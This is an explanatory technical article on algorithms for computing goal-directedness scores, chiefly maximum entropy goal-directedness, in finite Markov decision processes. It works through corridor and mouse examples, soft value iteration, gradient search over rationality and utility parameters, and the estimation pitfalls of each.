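# Algorithms for computing goal-directedness scores in finite Markov decision processes

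## What must be computed to score a policy's goal-directedness?

A goal-directedness score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it pursues none. Interest in these scores comes mainly from AI safety research, where many of the feared harms involve software that pursues a goal its makers never intended. Most published calculations use very small environments, such as a grid of forty squares, because a computer can work out exactly how a system pursuing a given goal would behave there.

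The scores are based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. He called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, in which an observer uses the laws of physics to predict behavior, such as the path of a falling stone.

Four proposals score goal-directedness by computing different quantities. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) computes the probability that recorded behaviour came from an "agent" with one of a list of goals, as opposed to a "device" that maps inputs straight to outputs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as the best accuracy with which imperfect pursuit of a goal can predict the policy's actions, minus the accuracy of random guessing. *Towards Measuring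 Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a given behaviour is to result from optimising randomly drawn rewards with how likely it is to result from drawing actions at random. Vanessa Kosoy's definition, in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023), rates a system highly when every program that does at least as well at some goal is much longer than a description of the goal and its accompanying beliefs.

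### States, actions and policies

Each of these requires a model of the world in which the system acts, usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. When both sets are finite, lookup tables can hold the entire model.

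Textbooks normally add a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or transition. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes that the learner knows the rewards from the start. Scoring usually begins without them, because it is not known what goal the system has, if any. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, also begins without them. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. IRL tries to find the goal, whereas a goal-directedness score measures how well any goal at all accounts for the behaviour. In scoring, a candidate reward function is called a utility function.

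As an example, a walker starts in cell 1 of a corridor with three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. It makes two moves, each left or right, and moving left from cell 1 leaves it in cell 1. The candidate goal is to finish in cell 3, with utility 1 for ending there and 0 for ending anywhere else. The walker can achieve this only by moving right twice.

The score is for a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In this example, the walker's policy is to move right with probability 0.9 in every cell. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Its probability is the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the world's probability for each resulting state. Moves in the corridor always have the same effect, so only the action probabilities matter. Right-right is the only successful sequence,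 reaching cell 3 with probability 0.81. Right-left (0.09) ends in cell 1, left-right (0.09) ends in cell 2, and left-left (0.01) never leaves cell 1. A walker that chose each move by tossing a coin would succeed with probability 0.25.

Expected utility is the average utility over trajectories, weighted by their probabilities, so it too is 0.81 for the walker. In longer problems, utility can arrive at every step, and the total is the sum over steps. The number of steps is the horizon. If there is no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each later step's utility, which keeps the sum finite and favours early success. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), indicates how far ahead rewards still matter. It is about 100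 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 10 for γ = 0.9, the value Xu and Rivera use in their small MDPs. The corridor has a known end, so γ can be 1.

When a policy is scored for goal-directedness, the discount factor is part of the hypothesis being tested. Suppose a system passes up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 2 two steps later. This choice is correct at γ = 0.9, where the later reward is worth 1.62 now, but wrong at γ = 0.5, where it is worth only 0.5.

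### The Bellman recursion

What would a perfect pursuer of cell 3 do? In the corridor one can list the four action sequences and pick the best. With twenty moves there are already more than a million, and once chance affects the moves, a fixed sequence is no longer enough: one needs an answer for every state that might come up. Richard Bellman's way round this, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, rests on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. So one can start at the end and work backwards:

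Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the next states s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here r is the immediate utility, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in s. The corridor gives utility only at the end, so r is zero until the last move. The whole calculation fits in three rows. Cell 3 does not appear because the walker cannot be there before its final move.

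| Moves left | Cell | Q(left) | Q(right) | Best value V | Value for the 0.9 walker | Value for a coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The last two columns come from the same backward pass, except that it averages over actions using the policy's own probabilities instead of taking the maximum. The pass therefore evaluates the given policy rather than looking for a better one.

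In the first row, the two moves tie when the walker is in cell 1 with one move left. It can no longer reach the goal, so both moves are worth nothing and the hypothesis "it wants to finish in cell 3" implies no prediction. The walker still goes right there nine times in ten. With two moves left in cell 1, right is the only good move, so the best action can depend on the time as well as the place. A policy for a problem with a fixed end may therefore differ from step to step.

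One run of this recursion for one utility function is a planning solve, the natural unit for measuring how much computation a score takes. When the process has no fixed end, the recursion has no last step to start from, so value iteration starts with a guess and repeats the update. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* includes a short proof that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

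An unmodified optimal policy is a poor predictor because it gives probability zero to every mistake, and the walker makes a mistake in a tenth of its moves. A single left move from cell 1 at the start would rule out the goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore let their hypothetical agent err at some rate ε. MacDermott and colleagues use soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum in the recursion with a smoothed version, and a rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Both methods still require solving the planning problem, in either its original or softened form.

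### The shared template

The scores use different notation but share a general procedure. One chooses candidate goals, computes the behaviour expected under each, compares it with the observed behaviour and with a baseline that assumes no goal, and combines the results across the candidates.

The choice of candidate utility functions matters even in the corridor, where a utility function over final cells is three numbers. The function (0, 0, 1) doesn't explain why the walker prefers to go right from cell 1 with one move left. Under (0, 0.5, 1), where cell 2 counts as half a success, right is the better move in every situation the walker can meet, so this function fits the walker more closely. Adding candidates never worsens the best fit, but the set can be too wide. MacDermott and colleagues note that if a utility function may reward the actions themselves, every deterministic policy reaches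 the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. They avoid this by defining utility over chosen variables, such as states, that exclude the actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a related point by asking whether a tennis player's goal is to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. They conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure. If an MDP's states don't record the margin, a utility function over those states cannot depend on it, so the choice of states settles the question. Their conclusion seems right but limited. In practice, it means that the state description and the candidate set are inputs to the calculation, and anyone who publishes a score has to publish them too.

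Computing the expected behaviour requires solving at least one planning problem for each candidate goal. A utility function only specifies preferences over cells, so getting action probabilities from it means working out which actions lead where.

The algorithm then compares the predicted probabilities with the actual choices, usually through logarithms, and with the baseline. A baseline is necessary because some goals are trivial to satisfy. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every path is equally good for obtaining cheese, so aimless wandering counts as optimal pursuit. In MEG, the predicted behaviour for such a goal and the baseline are both uniformly random, so the difference between them is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the difference is zero for any utility function the system cannot affect.

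Some baselines are harder to beat than others. The corridor walker looks purposeful compared with random moves. The device baseline of Orseau and colleagues consists of reactive rules that map the last action and what lies directly ahead to a next action. "Mostly go right" is one of the simplest such rules, so the goal of reaching cell 3 adds little to this baseline's predictions of the walker's moves. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a baseline to performance instead of prediction, with 0 for random performance and 1 for the best that the agent's capabilities allow. On a linear scale between those points, a walker capable of succeeding every time would score (0.81 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.75.

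The way a score combines goals determines how many planning solves it needs.

| Score | Goal-free baseline | Combination over goals | Planning solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Uniformly random actions | Maximum | One per trial setting of β and of the utility function |
| Orseau and colleagues | Reactive devices | Weighted sum | One per goal on the list |
| Xu and Rivera | Policies drawn at random | Sampling of reward functions | One per sampled reward function |

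Computing a maximum over utility functions requires a search, and the number of utility functions it must evaluate isn't known in advance. A weighted sum takes a fixed number of solves, which was four in the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, with its four coloured targets. Xu and Rivera use sampling and do the solving in advance. They solve thousands of random problems to train a classifier that learns to tell the two kinds of policy apart, after which scoring a new policy requires no further solves.

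Kosoy's definition fits the template only loosely, because it takes a maximum over goals but compares description lengths. For each goal, one must find the simplest of all possible policies that do at least as well as the observed one, and no algorithm can do this in general. In the corridor, the answer is easy to see because "always go right" is very short and succeeds every time. The walker can hardly score well when such a simple program outperforms it.

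### What the observer has access to

If the whole policy is known, every average in the template can be computed exactly. The corridor policy is a table of 0.9s and 0.1s, so the figure of 0.81 has no sampling error. Xu and Rivera's classifier also takes a whole policy as input, specified as one action for every state.

Often only trajectories are available. The formula of Orseau and colleagues is built for this case because it scores a recorded sequence of actions without using the policy that produced it. For MEG, MacDermott and colleagues replace the exact expectation with an average over recorded trajectories, which they describe as unbiased and consistent. The average is unbiased for any one fixed prediction, but choosing the best-fitting prediction on the same trajectories biases the result upwards. This bias shrinks with more trajectories. For example, if the only recorded trajectory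 shows the walker going right twice, the best fit is an agent that never makes a mistake. Estimates from few trajectories are also imprecise. The standard error of the walker's estimated success rate is about 0.12 with ten trajectories and about 0.012 with a thousand.

The policy's behavior is even harder to estimate in rarely visited states. The walker is in cell 1 with one move left in only 10% of its trajectories, so a set of ten recordings has about a 35% chance of missing that state. The missing data has a fairly small effect on MEG, which weights each state by how often the policy reaches it. It is a bigger problem for a classifier that requires an action for every state without this weighting.

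For a language model, trajectories may be the only sensible evidence, even when its internals are open. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids of up to 15 by 15 cells, with ten trajectories per grid, and estimated its policy by counting how often it took each action. They could not use the probabilities the model assigns to its next move, because once it has finished reasoning, its chosen move has a probability close to 1, however uncertain the choice was before then.

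Planning also requires either the transition probabilities or the ability to run new policies and observe where they lead. MacDermott and colleagues state that MEG cannot be computed from observational data alone. Suppose a second walker always goes right, so every recording shows cells 1, 2, 3 and two right moves. If left moves lead left, the walker pursues cell 3 perfectly. If both moves carry it one cell to the right, it will reach cell 3 whatever it chooses, and its score for that goal is zero. The recordings are identical in the two cases, and only trying the left move can distinguish them.

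## How is the score computed when the goal is known?

When the observer has a candidate goal, such as finishing in cell 3 of the corridor, computing maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) means fitting one number, the rationality parameter β. MacDermott and colleagues construct a family of model policies that pursue the goal with every possible degree of success, and the score depends on the model policy that best predicts the observed policy.

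### Why the model policies are soft-optimal

Suppose an observer knows only that a walker reaches cell 3 with probability 0.81. A walker that goes right with probability 0.9 on each move has this success rate, but so does one that goes right with probability 0.81 on its first move and always goes right after that. MacDermott and colleagues choose among such policies by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random one. Choosing a less random policy would mean assuming habits that can't be inferred from the success rate.

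The entropy of a single choice is minus the sum of p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of the actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A policy's entropy is the sum of the entropies of its decisions, averaged over the states it reaches. It includes only the randomness of the actions. Gleave and Toyer point out that if it also included the randomness of the world, the principle would favour actions with uncertain outcomes.

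For a single decision, the task is to maximise entropy while holding the average utility at some value u. The usual method is to give the constraint a multiplier, β, and maximise

entropy of p + β × (sum of p(a) U(a) over actions a)

Setting the derivative to zero gives log p(a) = βU(a) + a constant, so each action's probability is proportional to e^(βU(a)). The maximum is log Σ e^(βU(a)), the log-sum-exp.

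With several decisions, one does this for the last move and works backwards. The log-sum-exp at a state is the most that entropy and β-weighted utility can add up to from there on, so it serves as the payoff for reaching that state on the previous move. Dividing by β puts everything back in units of utility and gives soft value iteration:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (average of V(s′) over the next states s′)

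V(s) = (1/β) log Σ e^(βQ(s, a)), summing over actions a

π_β(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b)), summing over actions b

This recursion differs from the Bellman recursion only in the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in an MDP each attainable expected utility has exactly one maximum-entropy policy, and that this policy has the form above. The best attainable utility corresponds to β = ∞ and the worst to β = −∞. At β = 0, where the formula for V doesn't apply, they define the policy as uniformly random.

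In the corridor, a walker in cell 2 with one move left gets 1 for going right and 0 for going left, so V = (1/β) log(e^β + 1). In cell 1 with one move left both actions are worth 0, and V = (1/β) log 2. These are the payoffs for the first move, and the softmax gives

P(right on the first move) = (e^β + 1)/(e^β + 3)

P(right from cell 2) = e^β/(e^β + 1)

Multiplying the two gives the model's success rate, e^β/(e^β + 3). A quicker way to get this is to compute right-right's share of the total weight: right-right has utility 1 and weight e^β, while the three other sequences have utility 0 and weight 1 each. Gleave and Toyer prove that this works whenever the world involves no chance, because a trajectory's probability is then proportional to e raised to its total reward.

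The shortcut fails when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain utility of 0.5 and a gamble that yields 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected utility of 0.5, so the recursion gives each option a probability of one half for any β. Weighting each outcome by its probability times e^(β × utility) would instead give the gamble a probability of 79% at β = 4, which wrongly implies a preference for risk.

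The recursion also differs from a simpler model of imperfect choice, which applies the softmax to the ordinary optimal action values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the result the Boltzmann-rational policy. With β = log 9, this policy goes right with probability 0.9 in every corridor situation where the move matters, so it predicts the walker slightly better than any soft-optimal policy (a gain of 0.70 nats over random guessing, compared with 0.69). But it isn't the most random policy with a success rate of 0.81, so it isn't in the family of policies that MEG allows.

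### The definition and the one-decision mouse

The MEG of a policy π for a utility function U is the largest value, over all β including ±∞, of

E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/number of actions) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions in a trajectory, and E_π is the average over the trajectories that the observed policy produces. The first logarithm is large when the model assigned a high probability to what the system did. The second is the logarithm of the probability of the same action under random guessing.

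MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that makes a single decision. The mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.6. The model gives the mouse a probability of e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)) of going towards the cheese, which equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, or β = log 2. The model's average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing has an average of −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

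### Algorithm 1

For longer problems MacDermott and colleagues find β by gradient ascent. Their Algorithm 1 takes an MDP, a utility function and a policy, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting value for β and a learning rate α.
2. Run soft value iteration with the current β and apply the softmax to get π_β.
3. Compute the expected utility of the observed policy and that of π_β. Call the first minus the second g.
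4. Replace β with β + αg.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until β settles, then return the average log-probability gain over random guessing.

The observed policy's expected utility doesn't depend on β, so the algorithm needs to compute it only once. Everything else in the loop changes at each pass, so every trial value of β requires solving the planning problem again. The last step averages over the states and actions of the observed policy, not the model's.

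If the model does worse than the observed policy, g is positive and β rises, making the model more competent. If the model does better, β falls. Starting from β = 0 with α = 4, the first passes for the corridor walker are:

| Pass | β | Model's success rate | g | Gain over random (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.560 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.240 | 0.758 | 0.052 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 2.448 | 0.794 | 0.016 | 0.691 |
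| 4 | 2.512 | 0.804 | 0.006 | 0.691 |

The exact β solves e^β/(e^β + 3) = 0.81, which gives e^β = 0.81 × 3/0.19 = 12.79, so β is about 2.55. The score hardly changes over the last passes because the curve is flat near its peak, so a rough value of β is good enough.

At β = 2.55 the model gives right-right a probability of 0.81 and each of the other sequences 0.19/3, or 0.063. Its average log-probability is 0.81 log 0.81 + 0.19 log 0.063 = −0.695. Random guessing gives each sequence a quarter, for −1.386. The walker's score is therefore 0.69 nats, about half of the maximum of 2 log 2, or 1.39. One can also add it up by situation:

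| Situation | Share of trajectories | Walker goes right | Model goes right | Gain when it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, two moves left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.873 | 0.365 |
| Cell 2, one move left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.927 | 0.363 |
| Cell 1, one move left | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

A predictor that used the walker's true policy would gain 0.74 nats. The model gains 0.05 nats less, mostly because its predictions in the last row are no better than chance.

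### Why the search cannot get stuck

Gradient ascent is only safe if there is a single peak. Gleave and Toyer show that the average log-probability of the observed actions equals the observed policy's expected reward minus the soft value of the starting state. With βU as the reward, this becomes

accuracy(β) = β × (expected utility of π) − W(β)

where W(β) is the largest value, over all policies, of β × expected utility + entropy. For any one policy that expression is a straight line in β, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines always curves upwards. Subtracting it from another straight line leaves a curve that bends downwards everywhere, in other words a concave function. It has no false peaks, so bisection or any other one-dimensional search would work as well. In the corridor, the accuracy is 0.81β − log(e^β + 3).

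The slope of W at β is the expected utility of π_β, the policy that attains the maximum there. This explains the update rule in Algorithm 1, where g is the slope of the accuracy curve. At the peak of that curve, the model and the observed policy have the same expected utility.

At the peak, the accuracy equals minus the model's own entropy, so the score is the entropy of random action minus the highest entropy possible at the observed expected utility. For a known goal, MEG therefore depends on the policy only through its expected utility, which makes it a measure of performance in units of evidence. The walker that goes right with probability 0.81 and then always goes right also scores 0.69, although its behaviour is far more regular than that of the 0.9 walker.

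The score rises as performance moves away from the random level in either direction. A system that reliably avoids the goal has a negative β but can score as high as one that reliably achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by the sign of the difference from random performance if avoidance should count as negative. The performance-based score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* is already negative when performance is worse than random.

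A policy can also avoid a goal because of a single action in its starting state. A walker that goes left on its first move and right in every other situation never reaches cell 3, and it scores 0.29 for avoiding it. Its policy table differs in only one entry from that of the perfect walker, which scores 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can end up in different regions, and so get very different scores, because they take different actions in the starting state.

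### Optimal policies and ties

For a walker that always goes right, the model has to match a success rate of 1, but e^β/(e^β + 3) is below 1 for every finite β. The gradient therefore stays positive, and β grows without limit. The score stays finite because the gain, log 4 − log(1 + 3e^(−β)), approaches log 4, or about 1.386. The gain is 1.366 at β = 5 and within 0.0002 of the limit at β = 10, so a program can stop at β = 10.

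The maximum of 2 log 2 requires a unique optimal policy. If the goal is instead to finish anywhere except cell 3, three of the four action sequences achieve it. The most random optimal policy then gives each of the three a probability of one third, and any policy that always succeeds scores log 4 − log 3, or 0.29. In a deterministic environment, the score of an optimal policy is always the logarithm of the ratio of possible action sequences to optimal ones. Easier goals therefore give lower scores, because random actions achieve them more often. Duplicate actions can also lower the score. If the corridor walker had two buttons for moving right and one for moving left, four of the nine sequences would reach cell 3, and the optimal walker's score would drop from 1.39 to 0.81.

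When several actions tie for best, a program that chooses uniformly among them in each state can compute the wrong policy for β = ∞. The proof by MacDermott and colleagues describes the policy this way, which is correct for a single decision but not in general. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that in a finite MDP the soft-optimal policies converge to the optimal policy with the highest entropy overall. In their three-state example, that policy takes only one of two equally good actions, because that action leads to more freedom of choice later.

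In the corridor, when the goal is to avoid cell 3, both first moves are optimal, but going left leaves two good continuations and going right leaves one, so the true limit goes left with probability 2/3. A walker that always goes left and one that goes right and then left both achieve the goal every time and should score 0.29, but a program that used 1/2 instead of 2/3 would give them 0 and 0.69 respectively. Algorithm 1 avoids this error because it approaches the limit through finite values of β. However, very large values can make the results depend on numerical precision. When Jhaveri and colleagues took the equivalent of β up to a billion, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic led to different optimal policies.

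In the extreme case where every policy is optimal, as in the grid without cheese, the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the proof for goals beyond a system's influence also covers a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, since its movements do have effects. The score is still 0, because both actions have the same value. But they are right that no behaviour could score higher in this case, so we learn nothing from the score about this particular mouse.

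### Rescaling the utility

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so it should not affect the score. Making cell 3 worth 10 instead of 1 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the corridor model, the success probability becomes e^(10β)/(e^(10β) + 3) and the fitted β is 0.25 instead of 2.55, but the policy and score stay the same. Adding a constant to the utility function changes neither β nor the score. Multiplying it by a negative number flips the sign of β but also leaves the score unchanged.

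The standard model in maximum causal entropy IRL has no separate β. It normally doesn't need one, because it fits the weights of the reward function and their overall size with them. The trouble begins when someone plugs in a given utility function and leaves it at that, which amounts to fixing β at 1:

| Value of reaching cell 3 | Gain with β fixed at 1 | Fitted β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.55 | 0.69 |
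| 2 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 10 | −0.51 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

With a prize of 10, the plugged-in model predicts near-perfect play, so the walker's mistakes make the model's predictions worse than a coin flip. The mouse example shows the same effect. MacDermott and colleagues report that for a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utility improves the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018. For the mouse that succeeds with probability 0.8, doubling the utility worsens the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is below the −0.69 of random guessing.

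This is a general property of soft-optimal models. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that only two kinds of change to a reward function leave these models' predictions intact. Potential shaping adds a state-dependent bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The other kind moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. MEG is invariant to both because they leave the predictions intact for every β. Rescaling the reward is neither kind of change, but MEG is also invariant to it because it fits β.

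### Bounds, and comparing environments

MEG is never negative, because β = 0 gives the same predictions as random guessing and the best β can't do worse. It is never more than the sum of log(number of actions) over all decisions, because no prediction can give the actions taken a probability above 1. For n decisions with k actions each, this upper bound is n log k, although ties between actions may keep the score below it.

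The maximum score grows with n because the score measures evidence, and a longer trajectory contains more choices that could have gone otherwise. A score of 0.69 means that a typical trajectory doubles the odds of the fitted model against random action, so ten trajectories multiply them by about a thousand. Raw scores from environments of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A perfect walker scores 1.39 in a corridor with two moves and 6.93 in one with eleven cells and ten moves.

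Dividing the score by its ceiling corrects for corridor length only when the policy is perfect. A walker that goes right with probability 0.9 scores 0.69 in the short corridor, which is 50% of the ceiling there. In the long corridor, the same walker reaches the end 35% of the time and scores 1.77, which is only 26% of the ceiling. After one mistake, it can no longer reach the far end, and the model assigns equal probability to each action from then on. Longer corridors therefore leave more of the walker's behaviour unexplained.

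The ceiling also depends on how the MDP is formulated. MacDermott and colleagues define utility on the current state, not on where the next move leads. Writing the corridor in this form requires a third decision after the walker has reached its final cell. This decision has no effect, so it adds 0 to every score, but it raises the formal ceiling from 2 log 2 to 3 log 2. Comparisons are safest between policies in the same environment with the same goal. Across environments, it helps to report each score alongside the highest score that any policy could achieve for the goal.

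### Estimating the score from recordings

In the corridor, the score can be estimated from recorded trajectories just by counting successes. Eight successes in ten trajectories give e^β = 12 and a score of 0.67, nine give 0.95, and ten give 1.39. With ten recordings of the 0.9 walker, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.33 nats and is about 0.06 nats too high on average. A coin-tosser's true score is 0, but its estimate from ten recordings has an 8% chance of being 0.27 or more, which happens if it succeeds at least six times or never.

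Gleave and Toyer note that their formula for the accuracy assumes that recorded transitions occur with their true frequencies, which a small sample doesn't guarantee. If a chance gust carries a walker to its goal, its recorded utility goes up, and the update in Algorithm 1 raises β although the walker chose no better than before. Directly maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions avoids this problem. But the proof that there is only one peak relies on the same assumption, so with few recordings it is safer to try a range of values for β than to rely on a single hill-climbing search.

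## How is it computed when the goal must be searched for?

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. They score such a system by its largest known-goal MEG across a family of utility functions U^θ, where the parameters θ specify each function. The computation must therefore search over both θ and the rationality parameter β.

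### Any utility over the final cell

In the corridor, a natural family consists of every utility function over the final cell. The walker that goes right with probability 0.9 ends in cell 3 with probability 0.81, in cell 2 with probability 0.09 and in cell 1 with probability 0.10. With three adjustable utilities, the best model reproduces all three frequencies. Two action sequences, right-left and left-left, end in cell 1. The model has no reason to favour either, so each gets 0.05. Its average log-probability is

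0.81 log 0.81 + 0.09 log 0.09 + 0.10 log 0.05 = −0.687

Random guessing has an average of −1.386, so the score is 0.699. The known goal of finishing in cell 3 gives 0.691, so searching for the goal adds less than 0.01 nats. If cell 1 is worth 0 and cell 3 is worth 1, the best fit has cell 2 worth 0.21 and β at 2.79. The gain comes from the walker's choice in cell 1 with one move left, where the known-goal model gives moving right a probability of 0.5 and the fitted model gives it 0.64.

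Counting cell 2 as half a success gives a lower score here, only 0.673. A soft-optimal agent with these utilities ends in cell 2 about 16% of the time, nearly twice as often as the walker. The same utilities would suit a model agent that errs at a fixed rate.

### Algorithm 2

For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues extend their gradient method for a known goal. The family must be differentiable, meaning that small changes in θ change the utilities smoothly, as in a neural network. With one correction and one missing factor restored, their Algorithm 2 runs as follows:

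1. Choose starting values for θ and β and a learning rate α.
2. Run soft value iteration for U^θ and β to get the model policy.
3. Compute g_β, the observed policy's expected utility minus the model's.
4. Compute g_θ, the same difference for the gradient of the utility with respect to θ.
5. Replace β with β + αg_β, and θ with θ + αβg_θ.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until a stopping condition holds, then return the average log-probability gain over random guessing.

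Each pass changes the utility function, so each needs a new planning solve.

The θ step follows from the same accuracy formula as the β step, β × (expected utility of π) − W, where W is a maximum over all policies. Changing θ slightly affects W in two ways: the utilities change, and so does the policy that attains the maximum. The second effect vanishes to first order, because small changes of policy make no difference at a maximum. That leaves

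slope in θ = β × (average of ∇U^θ under π − average of ∇U^θ under the model)

Gleave and Toyer derive the same result by differentiating the soft value one step at a time. Their formula has no β because their model fixes it at 1, which may be why the factor is missing from Algorithm 2.

The θ update is printed as "θ ← β + α·g_θ", where β is clearly a misprint for θ. As written, the update would set every parameter of the utility function to nearly the same number on each pass. The experiments used code adapted from an existing library, so the misprint may not have affected them.

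The missing factor of β is harmless while β is positive, since it only changes the step length. When β is negative, the printed step goes in the wrong direction. For example, U = (0, 0, −1) with β = −1 describes a mild preference for cell 3, and the model succeeds with probability 0.48. The walker succeeds more often, so the printed step raises the utility of cell 3, which makes the model succeed less often because β is negative. The β update has the opposite effect, but for small steps the two updates together still lower the accuracy. Keeping β positive avoids the problem, and it excludes no models if the family contains the negative of each of its members.

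When θ is a table of utilities, β is redundant, because scaling the table has the same effect. The slope is then simply the difference between observed and predicted frequencies. With β fixed at 1, all utilities starting at 0 and α = 4, the corridor search goes like this:

| Pass | Model ends in cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Gain over random (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
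| 2 | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.910 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.848 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.817 | 0.698 |
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.095 | 0.811 | 0.699 |

### When the search has only one peak

This frequency matching comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart developed in his thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey look for the most random policy whose average features equal the observed ones. Features are measurable quantities, such as the number of visits to each cell. Each feature gets a multiplier, which acts as its weight in a utility function that is linear in the features. They also prove that this policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss for a predictor given only these averages and how the world responds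 to actions.

For a linear family, the accuracy is concave in the weights for the same reason that it is concave in β, so every local maximum is a global maximum. Ziebart and colleagues conclude that standard gradient methods find the best weights. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding result for discounted problems without a fixed end. In both settings, once the model's average features match the observed ones, no other linear utility function can achieve higher accuracy.

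The searched score for a linear family is therefore the entropy of random action minus the highest entropy compatible with the observed feature averages. In the corridor this is 1.386 − 0.687 = 0.699. The calculation fixes one average per feature, whereas the known-goal score fixes only the expected utility.

The objective is concave in the products of β and the weights θ, but not in β and θ as separate variables. When β = 0, the gradient with respect to θ is zero for any utilities, so a search that starts there can stall. Fixing β at 1 and letting θ absorb the scale avoids this.

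### Why a neural network gives only a lower bound

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, and its accuracy can have flat regions and local maxima below the global one. Even a one-parameter family can have a flat region. Let the utility of ending in cell c be c − θ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, which is how a single unit of a common type of network behaves. Setting θ = 1.73 gives the best utility function for the walker, with a score of 0.699. But at θ = 4 all three cells have a utility of 0, and small changes in θ or β don't affect the accuracy. Both gradients are zero, so Algorithm 2 stops and returns 0.

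MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that with such families their algorithm generally gives only a lower bound on the score. The bound is valid because the returned number is the accuracy gain of an actual member of the family, and the maximum can't be smaller. This argument requires the final planning solve to be accurate. If sampling replaces exact soft value iteration, they call the result an approximate lower bound.

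Zeng and colleagues speed up the search by alternating a single policy-improvement step with a single utility step, so they don't have to solve the planning problem afresh each time. For non-linear utilities, however, they guarantee only that the search approaches a point where the slope is zero, which may not be the maximum. To use their method for scoring, one would still want to solve the planning problem fully for the final utility function, because the intermediate policies aren't soft-optimal for any of the candidates.

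In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that a similar method can find the global optimum if the network has one very wide hidden layer. Such a network is almost linear in its weights near its random starting point, which makes the problem nearly concave. The slowest-shrinking error term in their convergence theorems is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many units. They leave networks of finite width to future work.

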